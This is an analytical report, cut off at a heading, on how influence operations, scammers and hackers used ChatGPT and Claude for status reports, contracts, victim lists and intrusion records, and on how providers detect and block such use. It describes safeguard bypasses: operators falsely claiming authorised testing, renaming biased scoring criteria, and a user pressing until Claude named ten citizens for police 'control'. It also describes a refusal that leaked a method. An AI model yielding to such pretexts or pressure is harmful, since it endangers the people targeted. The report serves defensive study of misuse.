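OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user whom the company linked to Chinese law enforcement. The user mainly asked ChatGPT to edit regular status reports on "cyber special operations", covert campaigns to sway public opinion and harass critics of the Chinese Communist Party. According to one report, 300 people did this work in the user's province, and other reports mentioned similar teams elsewhere.

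In mid-October 2025 the user asked for a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister and had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China. The user wanted operators to spread negative comments about her, attack her position on immigration, stir up complaints about the cost of living, accuse her of far-right leanings, direct anger at US tariffs and post favourable accounts of life in Inner Mongolia. ChatGPT refused, and the user stopped for a while.

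At the end of the month the user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on the same campaign. The report included five of the six elements, leaving out Inner Mongolia. It also listed hashtags the operators had launched. OpenAI found one of them, Japanese for "right-wing symbiont", on X, Blogspot and the art-sharing site Pixiv from late October. OpenAI says the user edited status reports with ChatGPT, but does not say outright whether this was one of them.

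It is also unclear which AI model, if any, helped with the campaign. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* reported that the operators had likely used Chinese models on their own computers. CyberScoop's *Chinese group’s ChatGPT use reveals worldwide harassment campaign against critics* said the operators had probably prepared the campaign with another model. OpenAI's report concludes only that the campaign seems to have gone ahead without ChatGPT. One Pixiv account that used the hashtag labeled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated.

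### What the refusal achieved

The refusal kept ChatGPT out of the planning, but it probably did not delay the campaign much. One Pixiv account published all its posts on 27 October, about two weeks after the user asked for the plan. The user had already chosen the lines of attack, so ChatGPT could have added detail, better wording and perhaps a few ideas. We can't know whether these would have brought the campaign a larger audience. Hardly anyone saw the campaign. The YouTube videos had single-digit views, the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108, and the user reported that platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days.

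Editing a report after the operators have posted their content can help the organisation decide what to try again. In one case, the user quoted a security official on an attempt to use forged US county court documents to get a social media platform to remove content. The official noted that nobody had completed the attempt but thought it showed potential. The user's reports also sorted more than 100 tactics by theme, so they resemble a training manual.

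Investigators learned a great deal from such reports, but ChatGPT did not have to help with the reports for that to happen. Lyngaas wrote in *A Chinese official’s use of ChatGPT accidentally revealed a global intimidation operation* that the official had used ChatGPT "like a diary". The user supplied the report's text with the request to edit it, so OpenAI's investigators would have had it even if ChatGPT had refused.

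The investigators did need the user to keep coming back. One refusal in October did not drive this user away, but repeated refusals probably would have. The reports described colleagues using AI for internal documentation, mainly open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. A provider can therefore still learn from reports it refuses to edit, though perhaps not for long, since the user can switch to another model.

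The late-October request was also much less ambiguous than most requests to edit an office document, because it concerned a campaign that ChatGPT had just refused to plan. ChatGPT may not have had access to the earlier exchange if the user had started a new session, but OpenAI could see the whole account and connect the two requests. The company banned the account but did not say when.

China rejected the accusations. Savov's Bloomberg report *OpenAI says ChatGPT refused to help Chinese influence operations* quotes foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning as saying on 26 February that she was not familiar with the matter and did "not see any basis for this accusation". The next day she called the allegations completely groundless, according to Jiji Press' *OpenAI Reports Chinese Official Tried to Attack Takaichi* (2026). Neither remark appears in the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson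 Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on February 26, 2026* or in its transcript for 27 February, so both are known only from news agencies. Neither agency quotes her on the hashtags or any other specific evidence.

### How much of the reports was true

An official who reports to a superior has reason to exaggerate. OpenAI said it could not "prove or disprove all the user's claims", but it compared several of them with public material.

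| Claim in the user's reports | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| Operators launched a hashtag against Takaichi | A small number of posts from late October 2025 |
| They spread a fake obituary of the dissident Jie Lijian | Voice of America described such a rumour in 2023, and an X account had posted an obituary |
| They built a website exposing more than 20 dissidents | A site with the same unusual name, which OpenAI had linked to a Chinese campaign in 2024 |
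| Their complaints led X to restrict the account of another critic, Hui Bo | X had restricted the account, but the reason is unconfirmed |
| They tested the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 | No confirmation |
| They posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident | No confirmation |

The rumour about Jie is one of the weaker matches, because it had been public since 2023 and an ambitious official could have taken credit for someone else's work. The Takaichi hashtag is better evidence, because so few people used it that an outsider was unlikely to know about it. One X account also links the hashtag to other targets in the user's reports. The account posted the hashtag in November, and in January it had insulted the dissident Li Ying, known online as Teacher Li, and the human rights group Safeguard Defenders.

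The user also reported weak results. One update recorded more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, but fewer than 150 of them, or less than 0.3%, received more than 300 shares or comments. A unit that only wanted to boast might have left out the engagement figure, though a manager who has to justify hundreds of salaries may care more about the number of posts.

### A scam's daily list of victims

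The February report also covers a romance scam that OpenAI named "Date Bait" and judged highly likely to have originated in Cambodia. The scammers advertised a fake dating and escort service to Indonesian men. A chatbot posing as a receptionist sent the men to the messaging app Telegram. There, staff and automated accounts flirted with them and then persuaded them to pay for a series of "tasks". Internally, the scammers called the last and largest payment the "kill".

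The scammers used ChatGPT to help write daily reports on their victims. A translated excerpt that OpenAI published lists each victim's identity and status, the staff assigned to the case and an estimated kill value in Indonesian rupiah. The scammers worked out this sum themselves, and ChatGPT only helped to record it. GTG-2002's operator, by contrast, had Claude read victims' accounts and suggest how much to demand.

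A list like this still helps a supervisor. Judging by their own messages, the scammers were dealing with hundreds of people at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not verify these figures. If 300 targets brought in $3,000 in a day, the average would be $10 each, so most would have paid little or nothing that day. A supervisor with estimates for every victim could assign the best employees to the victims with the most money left.

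The published sums may also contain errors. In one letter, the scammers told a victim to pay 20.5 million rupiah to correct an invented data error. OpenAI converts this to $12,000, but at roughly 16,500 rupiah to the dollar it is about $1,200.

Translation may have been more useful to the supervisors than the reports. They spoke Chinese and the workers spoke Indonesian, and ChatGPT translated messages between them. Without it, the scam would have needed interpreters or supervisors who spoke Indonesian. The scammers also tracked the performance of three departments, called Lead Generation, Reception Team and Supervisor Team.

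An earlier OpenAI report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), described a similar scam network, also apparently in Cambodia, that tried to use AI to make its existing workflows "more efficient and error-free". One user in the "Date Bait" network gave "scammer" as their occupation when asking ChatGPT for tax advice.

### Reports for clients and superiors

Contractors have to show their clients that they are working. A hired operator in Pakistan asked ChatGPT to help carry out instructions for an influence campaign about the arrest in Argentina of a Russian accused of leading a cult. The instructions called for 20 posts a day from each fake account and daily progress updates. The February report does not say whether ChatGPT wrote any of the updates.

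OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes such reports in more detail. In a campaign OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon", users in China generated comments and comic strips blaming data centres for Americans' rising electricity bills. OpenAI thinks the users probably worked at a private Chinese technology company that had provincial governments as clients.

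They also had ChatGPT generate, polish and edit work reports. One described how the team planned to build believable Facebook accounts, combine ordinary posts with paid advertising, test topics on different audiences and keep the platform from removing the accounts. This was closer to a business plan than a status report, and advice on which topics attract readers could improve the next campaign. The published description does not separate ChatGPT's ideas from the users' own, so it is hard to say how much the users gained beyond better writing.

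In a second campaign, "Tech and Tariffs", users generated cartoons and comments criticising US trade and technology policy and edited work reports. OpenAI says little about what those reports contained. The users' vocabulary resembled that of China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish which institution they worked for. They also asked for a system to monitor people's posts and received about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but not on collecting it.

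Neither campaign attracted much attention. Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's investigations of such operations, said in Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) that the data-centre debate "existed already" and that China was trying to interfere in it. OpenAI has a stake in that debate because it needs data centres. OpenAI also linked the second campaign to X accounts that falsely accused the company of losing users' data.

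Reporting made up an even larger part of a Russian operation that OpenAI called "Dark Clark". OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) has separate sections on internal reporting for this case and an Iranian one. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the Russians mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. In most cases OpenAI did not see them generate material for the campaign itself.

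The reports described the Social Research Center, which the Russians appear to have controlled through an invented woman named Mia Clark. The centre claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America, but the operation mostly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. OpenAI believed the centre's local employees had "no idea that they were working for a Russian operation" (quoted in Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). Much of the centre's published work was these employees' own research.

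### Contracts and scores for radio staff

GTG-04001, a case in Anthropic's September 2026 report, involved a different kind of management document. A Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used Claude to produce material for Radio Lengo Songo, a local station with ties to the Russian mercenary company Wagner. The broadcasts favoured Russia and the Central African government and attacked France and the opposition. Anthropic linked the operator to a Wagner influence branch that it believes Russia's foreign intelligence service took over in late 2023.

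Claude wrote employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent". It also wrote job descriptions, a system for scoring staff and a procedure for dismissing people after three strikes. The operator then scored employees' articles against the system's criteria and asked Claude whom to keep and whom to fire. When Claude pointed out that the criteria gave weight to politics, the operator renamed them in neutral terms and kept the scoring.

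Unlike a status report, a scoring system influences what employees write next. A journalist who loses points for an article that is not pro-Russian enough has reason to write the next one differently, even without an order. Claude's help with the scoring may therefore have affected far more broadcasts than Claude drafted. Anthropic does not say whether employees signed the contracts or whether anyone lost a job, so the size of the effect is unknown.

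Claude refused the operator's most aggressive request, to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. The operator then used claims from anonymous sources instead. As in the Takaichi case, the refusal denied the operator one document but did not end the operation. It may still have protected the people the operator wanted to name.

A report can itself create such a danger. In another case from September, Claude at first refused to produce a weekly report for Chinese "stability maintenance", the official term for suppressing dissent. The user persisted, and Claude eventually wrote guidance that named ten private citizens for police "control". Anthropic linked the user to a police academy. Anyone who judged such a request by its format, a routine weekly report, would miss what the police might do with the result.

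### Routine help and what it revealed

Most of this assistance replaced ordinary office work. An employee who writes well could have polished the Chinese status reports or drafted the contracts in Bangui, and these organisations already had staff. But Anthropic says that three Iranian propaganda operations, which it tracks together as GTG-34001, did their administrative work mainly with Claude, including manuals, campaign plans and a nine-part ministerial portfolio. Anthropic thinks this work would otherwise have needed a fully staffed office, though it gives no estimate of the hours saved.

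Both companies rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (material confined to one community on one platform) to 6.

| Operation | Main paperwork | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| "Tech and Tariffs" | Edited work reports | 1 |
| GTG-34001 | Manuals, campaign plans, ministerial documents | 3 |
| GTG-04001 | Contracts, job descriptions, staff scores | 4 |
| "Dark Clark" | Reports to a superior | 5 |

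The ratings do not measure how much the paperwork helped. GTG-04001 had a radio station, and "Dark Clark" had researchers who believed in their work. The highest-rated operation used little AI-written campaign material, so counting model-generated posts would be a poor way to judge how dangerous an operation is.

Investigators learned a lot from the documents. The Takaichi report gave OpenAI hashtags to search for, and one of them led to an X account that had attacked other targets. The June work reports described how the "Data Center Bandwagon" team chose its audiences and what it knew about Facebook's defences. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reported that the Russians' updates to their bosses exposed campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia. The Iranian users hid their locations but repeatedly told Claude their employers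 and roles, and had it produce documents with their institutions' names in the footers.

People are likely to be franker with a superior than with the public, and a good status report records who did what, for whom and with what result. This makes it more useful to an investigator than a batch of fake comments. But investigators may mistake plans for activity. A user linked to the Russian propaganda network Rybar had ChatGPT edit proposals for interference in African elections, the largest with an annual budget of up to $600,000. OpenAI could not find matching activity on the ground.

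The documents did not always reveal the operators. Anthropic found GTG-04001 after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russian influence. The project also independently confirmed who was involved. OpenAI learned about the work of hundreds of Chinese operators from one person's account. Any colleagues of that person who wrote their reports with a model running on their own computers would have got much the same editing without showing the reports to an American company.

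## What Anthropic's 2026 reports show across many operations

A single intrusion can't show how often attackers have a model keep their records. Anthropic published two wider collections of evidence in 2026. In June, Guru and colleagues at the company analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, but their study counts attack techniques and hardly covers documents. In September, Anthropic reported on individual operations it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. That report describes the documents, but in cases Anthropic picked because they were unusual.

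### How Anthropic chose and mapped the accounts

Anthropic found the 832 accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations. It banned others in the same period, but Guru and colleagues kept only accounts with enough detail to identify the techniques. The sample therefore probably overrepresents busy users, since a user banned after one request leaves little to study.

The researchers summarized what each account had done and matched the techniques it used to version 18 of MITRE ATT&CK. The catalogue sorts techniques by tactic, meaning the goal a technique serves, such as getting into a network or copying data out of it. They recorded 13,873 observations, which covered 482 techniques and all 14 tactics. That is about 17 observations per account, close to the median of 16 different techniques per account, so an observation seems to mean that an account used a technique at least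 once, no matter how often.

| What people used Claude for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing capabilities, mostly malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 65% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 56% |
| Weakening security tools | 55% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

Most of these people wanted help with preparation. The 56% seems inconsistent with that, because an intruder has to be inside a computer before collecting its data, and few accounts used Claude to move around a network. Many of these people probably had Claude write programs that steal data. If the summaries mentioned such a program, the mapping could count the technique even if nobody ever ran it.

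Only 54 accounts used Claude for lateral movement. Their operators had the most obvious need for campaign records, but someone who only scans targets from outside may keep records too, so 54 is not an upper limit on the number of accounts that kept them.

### A risk score with three parts

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a score from 0 to 100:

risk score = threat + vulnerability + impact

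| Part | Points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Intent, technical skill, intelligence about the person or group, attempts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How far the model could enable the harm, and the type of access to it |
| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or potential consequences |

Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero in one makes the whole score zero. Guru and colleagues added them instead, to catch dangerous accounts even when one part was missing or unclear. Suppose someone clearly means harm and has had Claude write working malware, but has no known victim. Their account would get 30 points for threat, 30 for vulnerability and none for impact, for a total of 60 instead of zero. The score ranks accounts by how much they should worry a defender, but it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

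Claude graded each account's technical skill from its prompts and tool use. When an agent carries out much of an operation, this grade may partly measure the agent's skill. To check how much this mattered, Guru and colleagues removed skill from the score, and the ranking of the 832 accounts hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 would mean an identical order). Skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the score.

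The number of techniques an attacker used was also a poor guide to their skill. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled people used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

Lateral movement was the best single sign of a high score. The 54 accounts that used it averaged 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole sample. Some of this gap may come from the scoring method, because Guru and colleagues list lateral movement among the activities they weight most heavily. The link would be more persuasive if these accounts had also caused more damage by a measure outside the score, such as the number of confirmed victims.

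### Why the scores rose

The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months of the study to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues took this as a sign that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations with greater ease, though they acknowledged that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

The techniques changed much less than the scores. The median account used 16 techniques in both halves, and the most common ones stayed roughly the same. Account discovery, in which an intruder finds out which user accounts exist on a network, rose by 8.9%, while phishing fell by 8.6% and capability development by 12%. These changes suggest a move towards work inside networks, but they seem too small to explain by themselves why the share of riskier accounts grew by more than 22 percentage points.

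Better models may also have contributed to the increase. The vulnerability part of the score depends on how much the model could help, and Claude improved during the year, so the same request might have earned more points in early 2026 than in spring 2025. The cut-off could also exaggerate a modest change. If many accounts were just below medium risk, a rise of a few points each would have moved a large share of them into the higher class. Breaking the increase into its three parts would help separate these explanations.

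GTG-1002 used 30 techniques across 13 of the 14 tactics and scored the full 100, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30 techniques. Guru and colleagues attribute GTG-1002's score to the scaffolding that let Claude link the steps.

That explanation is reasonable, but the score can't be used to test it because none of its three parts measures scaffolding directly. The vulnerability part gives extra points for agentic tools, yet 80% of all the accounts misused Claude Code. Anthropic had also investigated GTG-1002 unusually closely and knew about its victims. An equally dangerous group with unknown victims could have received fewer points for impact.

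### What the catalogue leaves out

ATT&CK describes each step of an attack separately, such as scanning a network, stealing a password or using that password on another machine. In June 2026 it had no entry for an agent that chose, connected and carried out those steps without waiting for a person. Two groups could therefore have identical lists of techniques even if one had a person type every command and the other left its agents to work overnight.

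Guru and colleagues want new categories that cut across the existing ones, and Anthropic is discussing this with MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains the catalogue. Version 20 of the catalogue followed on 13 October. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for that month lists new AI-related techniques and adds the breach of Mexican government agencies as a campaign. According to Rees, in *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, the new techniques include two forms of prompt injection, or slipping instructions to a model to make it misbehave. Those entries cover attacks on AI systems, not attacks that a model runs on something else.

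Guru and colleagues do not report how many of the 832 accounts had Claude keep records of attacks. Version 18 of the catalogue had no category that would have led them to count this. MITRE now files GTG-1002's documentation under "Generate Content", a technique that SCYTHE, a security company, lists among the additions in version 19. MITRE released that version in April 2026, after the study period had ended.

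Matching the accounts to the newer version would not completely solve this. Rees places "Generate Content" among the techniques for preparing resources, so a phishing email may end up under the same heading as a log of stolen passwords. Researchers would have to search the account summaries, or the sessions themselves, for notes that Claude wrote for later use. Recording who read the notes would also help, since a file that only another agent opens has a different purpose from a briefing for a manager.

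The large share of Claude Code users doesn't provide an estimate either. Coding agents often keep progress files, but most of these accounts were developing malware, so their files may list a program's unfinished features rather than document an intrusion.

### GTG-10007: a record that chose the next targets

The September report has much more on how attackers used saved files. GTG-10007 was a group of Chinese-speaking operators, probably based in Changsha, China, who targeted roughly fifty organisations. Their campaign records held targets, credentials and instructions, as well as the state of each operation, so Claude could resume where it had stopped.

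GTG-10007's agents also searched for exposed systems, compared possible ways in with known weaknesses, and added their findings to a project memory, which expanded the list of targets for the next round. The group's operators set the initial scope, but the recorded findings influenced where the agents looked afterwards. In GTG-1002's campaign, people chose the organisations to attack.

Mistakes in such a record could lead the agents to irrelevant targets, but scanning a few extra systems takes little effort. The group was more careful in its search for unknown software flaws, where a false result could waste days. It told its agents to support their findings with evidence and to test attack code on copies of the products in a lab. One of these workflows produced more than a dozen new flaws in a month that Anthropic calls "possible". Anthropic does not say how many proved to be real.

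Thirteen other agents collected public material on a schedule, including military and government publications. Software then summarised and scored the material in the style of an intelligence report and delivered digests to a portal. The digests were close to an automatic version of the reports that Conti's managers had to keep asking for. Anthropic does not say who read the digests or whether anyone acted on them.

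### GTG-20006: manuals for a model

GTG-20006 used written instructions more than records of past work. Anthropic considers it a Russian espionage operation and says this attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the operator to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group tied to the Russian state. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and was particularly interested in military drones.

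The operator kept reusable instruction files for Claude's recurring jobs, from setting up phishing campaigns to maintaining malware. One workflow checked whether security products had detected the group's programs. If they had, agents altered and rebuilt the programs until they were no longer detected. The operator mostly stepped in to improve the instructions.

These files resemble Conti's training manuals, except that a model reads them. Conti had to wait for newcomers to read and remember a new version, whereas Claude could follow a correction from GTG-20006's operator in the next run. A mistake would also recur in every run until someone noticed it. The instructions probably saved the operator a great deal of repeated explanation, but Claude did not necessarily write them, so they are weaker evidence of AI-written documentation than GTG-1002's files.

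Anthropic argues that this cycle of detection and rebuilding could, "at least in theory", let an attacker move faster than defenders can add new detections. The report doesn't compare how long a rebuild took with how long security companies needed to recognise the new version.

GTG-20006 also used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. The group took more than 300,000 national identity records from one government technology authority in North Africa. Someone still had to decide what was useful, and Anthropic says a human made each targeting decision.

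### GTG-50020: a report with a check built in

The Russian-speaking criminal behind GTG-50020 attacked hotel-booking and financial technology companies. In one case, the criminal took about 26 gigabytes of data and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it, through extortion or a sale. The criminal later attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days.

For each target, this criminal kept a file that set the scope of the work. Several agents then searched in parallel for weaknesses and ways in. The workflow retested each finding and, if it gave working access, merged it into a growing report before moving on to the next target.

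A rough calculation shows why the second test is valuable. At the Stanford agent's 82% accuracy, a plan based on three findings would have about a 55% chance of being entirely right. If a second test removed four-fifths of the false findings and none of the true ones, about 96% of the remaining findings would be correct, and the plan's chance would rise to 88%. Anthropic has not published GTG-50020's actual error rates, and a test that repeated the agent's original mistake would help much less.

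GTG-50020 took less care with a second, more autonomous system, in which agents attacked web applications without supervision and saved potential findings and credentials to the operator's workspace. Anthropic does not mention a second test there, so entries from this system could deserve less trust than entries from the first, even though the same person used both.

### Summaries for extortionists and a search engine for activists

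Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50014, left Claude to find the valuable data. Claude studied the victim's systems, wrote and ran programs, summarised the results and continued until it had finished. The operators often did not understand the systems they had broken into, so they relied on Claude's summaries more than an experienced intruder would.

They also tested stolen credentials before using or selling them, and one operator sorted the verified ones into a chat group with more than 100 categories. The affiliates kept a separate collection of stolen material for each victim. Ordinary software can produce inventories like these, and Anthropic doesn't say that Claude wrote the entries.

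In one attack on a software provider, the intruders extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Over about 34 hours, they then copied more than 2,100 sets of access tokens, which work like temporary passwords. AI agents did nearly all the work. A simple script can copy thousands of tokens once someone has found them, so the number copied is not good evidence of what AI contributed. Claude probably helped more earlier, in working out how an unfamiliar system stored the tokens.

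GTG-50029 was a single French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, media organisations and think tanks in spring 2026. The activist broke into at least 14 of 42 tracked targets. Different agents handled reconnaissance, reviewed code and vetted findings from several AI models. A second model may catch some of the first one's mistakes, though both can also miss the same ones.

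With Claude's help, the activist built a search service that combined stolen files with older leaks and let visitors look up people affiliated with a political movement by name. It held tens of millions of entries, including national health identifiers. The service could be used to harm the people listed in it without a ransom demand or another break-in, whereas most inventories help the intruder manage an operation.

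### How far the method has spread

Anthropic says that GTG-1002's way of working has reached every class of attacker it investigated. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* presented the report as evidence that AI has removed state hackers' skill advantage over lone criminals. The evidence that autonomous attacks have spread this widely is stronger than the evidence that campaign records have.

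| Group | Type of operator | Written material that Anthropic describes | Saved history of the campaign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking espionage group | Targets, credentials, progress, instructions | Yes |
| GTG-20006 | Russian espionage operator | Reusable instructions | Not described |
| GTG-50020 | Russian-speaking criminal | Scope for each target, running report | In part |
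| GTG-50014 | Suspected affiliates of an extortion group | Summaries, sorted stolen data | Not described |
| GTG-50029 | Lone activist | Search service for stolen data | Not described |

Only GTG-10007 clearly kept a full persistent campaign record. The others may have kept one too, but that is an inference from how agents work. Some influence operators also worked from saved files, reusing written doctrine almost word for word across hundreds of sessions or keeping shared lists of approved sources. People who produced propaganda from the same files did not have to coordinate or even know one another.

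Anthropic warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and describes them as the most notable and novel it has found. The case of one activist who ran a campaign with agents shows that an activist can do it, but not how common it is. The June study is a better guide to frequency, although it also left out accounts with too little detail. In that sample, most people were still using Claude to prepare tools. The two collections overlap by about four months, so some of the same operators may be in both.

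Anthropic also sees only what people do with its own models. It could miss entire campaigns that use a competitor's model, and attackers who switch between models may show it only part of their work. This could make the spread look smaller than it is. The choice of notable cases makes it look larger, and nobody can say which effect is stronger.

The operators' backgrounds weaken the claim about skill. GTG-50020's operator had carried out intrusions before. One member of GTG-10007 had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. AI may have let these people do the work of a larger team, but they were not beginners. GTG-50029 is the more interesting case because one person managed many break-ins and built a large search service, but Anthropic does not say how much experience that person had.

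It is also unclear whether GTG-10007 should be classed with state services. The information it collected matched the priorities of Chinese intelligence, but two of its operators were undergraduates, and Anthropic names no agency that directed them. The group scanned foreign governments but carried out hands-on intrusions only against victims in China. Anthropic doesn't explain why, though students or a contractor might have reasons to work that way.

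The groups may have adopted similar methods without copying one another. Anthropic found no connection between its cases, and several of the groups used public attack frameworks that supply much of the same scaffolding. Others could have developed similar methods independently, because people who use agents for long projects tend to face the same problems with the agents' memory and with checking their work. Stopping GTG-1002 would therefore probably not have prevented the later cases, although defenders face the same methods either way.

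Evidence from outside Anthropic suggests that the tools have spread more widely. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers counted 8,427 exposed control panels for ARTEX, an AI hacking framework. About 90% first appeared after the framework's removal from GitHub. The researchers counted internet addresses, so the number of users could be smaller, and some of those users may be students or security professionals. Gambit's investigation in Mexico and Amazon's discovery of the FortiGate attacker are better evidence that criminals used models in actual break-ins.

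### What Google, Microsoft and Verizon saw

Google's Mandiant still attributed the vast majority of successful intrusions in 2025 to human and systemic failures. This is compatible with Anthropic's findings because Mandiant studies organisations that were broken into, whatever tools the intruders used, while Anthropic studies people who used Claude, many of whom may never have broken into anything. An attacker can also use an AI agent to exploit a weak password, and both companies' descriptions of that intrusion would be correct.

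Microsoft's work confirms part of one case. In July 2026, Microsoft described a method of stealing data and delivering malware through hotel Wi-Fi, which it called CaptiveCrunch. Anthropic says GTG-20006 used this method to reach officials and drone manufacturers. It cites Microsoft only for the method, so the evidence for Claude's role still comes from Anthropic.

Verizon's 2026 breach report is not fully independent of Anthropic. According to jcmunera's *2026 dbir ai as catalyst*, its section on AI used data on 793 people or groups that Anthropic had acted against, and Guru and colleagues confirm that they supplied 11 months of data. News Times' *ai related data breaches surging verizon report says* (2026) quotes Verizon's cautious assessment that AI's main effect is "automating and scaling techniques defenders already know how to detect", which Verizon warned might soon be out of date.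 THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) reports much the same finding from research released around the Black Hat security conference in August.

Anthropic largely agrees with them about the attacks themselves. It says none of its September cases depended on an entirely new technique, and it attributes the change to cheaper labour. It also found that the more autonomous attacks were not always the more harmful ones, since people directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

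None of this shows how common AI-written records are. A victim's network may show that someone stole a password, but the agent's record of it is normally on the attacker's computer. MITRE's *Query Public AI Services* (2026) describes a similar problem with attackers who use chatbots to research their targets, since much of that activity takes place where the target organisation cannot see it. The companies that run the models are in the best position to count such records because they can see the text as a model writes or reads it.

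## How model providers refuse, block and detect such requests

A company that runs a language model can read attack documentation as the model writes it, but often can't tell from the text whether anyone has committed a crime. A penetration tester's report to a client contains much the same findings, inventories and recommendations as an intruder's records.

A note about an invented company might read, "A staff account opens the finance server. The customer database is readable from there. Check the backup server next."

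| | Authorised test | Crime |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the note | The same | The same |
| Permission | The company signed a contract for the test | None |
| Reader | The company's head of security | An extortionist |
| What the reader does with it | Closes the gap | Steals the database |

The model receives only the text of the note. The user may add that a contract exists, but the model usually cannot verify this. GTG-1002's operators and the attacker in Mexico both passed their work off as authorised testing.

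Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes its tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation it cannot verify somewhat more readily than the earlier Claude Opus 5. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Anthropic offers Fable to everyone with stronger safeguards and Mythos to vetted users with looser ones.

Summaries of stolen data raise the same problem. A hospital whose patient files were stolen needs a list of what the thieves took so it can warn the patients. An extortionist wants the same list to pressure the hospital. Either could upload the files and ask a model to sort them by type and sensitivity.

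### Safeguards within one conversation

Developers train a model on examples of harmful requests until it declines similar ones. A trained model can base its decision on the whole conversation, including files that an agent opens, and can refuse one part of a task while helping with the rest. But the decision depends partly on what the user says, so a plausible lie can change it.

A refusal can also provide some of what the user wanted. In one of Anthropic's election tests, a user kept rewording a request for a list of supporters with invented identities. Mythos 5.1 kept declining, but in its refusals it described how to put such a list together.

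Providers therefore add a misuse classifier, a separate model that checks the exchange and can block it. After redeploying Fable 5 in the summer of 2026, Anthropic published the four categories that its cybersecurity classifiers are meant to tell apart.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing malware, moving stolen data to an attacker's devices | Block |
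| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, lateral movement | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Log analysis, incident response | Allow |

Anthropic writes that legitimate and harmful uses in the high-risk category differ in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". It blocks both until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust.

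None of the four categories mentions report writing. A penetration test report could fall under testing, which Anthropic blocks, or under the analysis of logs and incidents, which it intends to allow. The outcome probably depends largely on whether the user asks the model to continue the test or only to write up the results.

Anthropic also blocks some harmless requests on purpose. Its classifier lets a request through only if it looks clearly safe, and Anthropic calls the extra blocking a safety margin. A wider margin catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate work. Fable 5 had a wider margin than earlier models because it was better at hacking.

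A weaker model may still answer a blocked request. At Fable 5's launch, SC Media reported that Anthropic would block some cybersecurity tasks and pass others to Claude Opus 4.8, a less powerful model. Fable 5.1 does the same on most of Anthropic's products, and the company concludes that it gives attackers no more help than Opus 4.8 does. The fallback is a sensible limit on finding new software flaws, where Fable's extra ability would matter most, but it limits paperwork much less, because a weaker model can also sort a list of passwords or summarise a server. The attacker in Mexico got 2,597 reports out of GPT-4.1, which was already an old model. The fallback hardly affects an attacker who only wants a report unless Opus 4.8 recognises the problem and refuses.

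Running a large classifier on every conversation would be expensive, so providers screen the traffic first. Anthropic does this with a probe, a small program that reads the model's activations (the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text). The probe checks all traffic and sends any conversation that seems related to cybersecurity to a language model trained as a classifier. The system then combines the two results to decide whether to block the conversation.

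OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for the model OpenAI released in September. In higher-risk uses, if the activations suggest that Astra is about to produce harmful content, the system pauses the answer for a separate check. OpenAI also runs a fast classifier on every conversation to pick out those about cybersecurity and biology. A slower model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, then compares the flagged answers with a list of threats and blocks any answer that carries a high risk.

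Probes need little extra compute because the model computes its activations anyway. The patterns differ from model to model, so OpenAI has to train new probes for each one. A probe may detect that a conversation concerns stolen passwords, but it cannot establish whether the user has permission for the work, because the activations contain no more information about a contract than the model received.

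### Why most alarms are false

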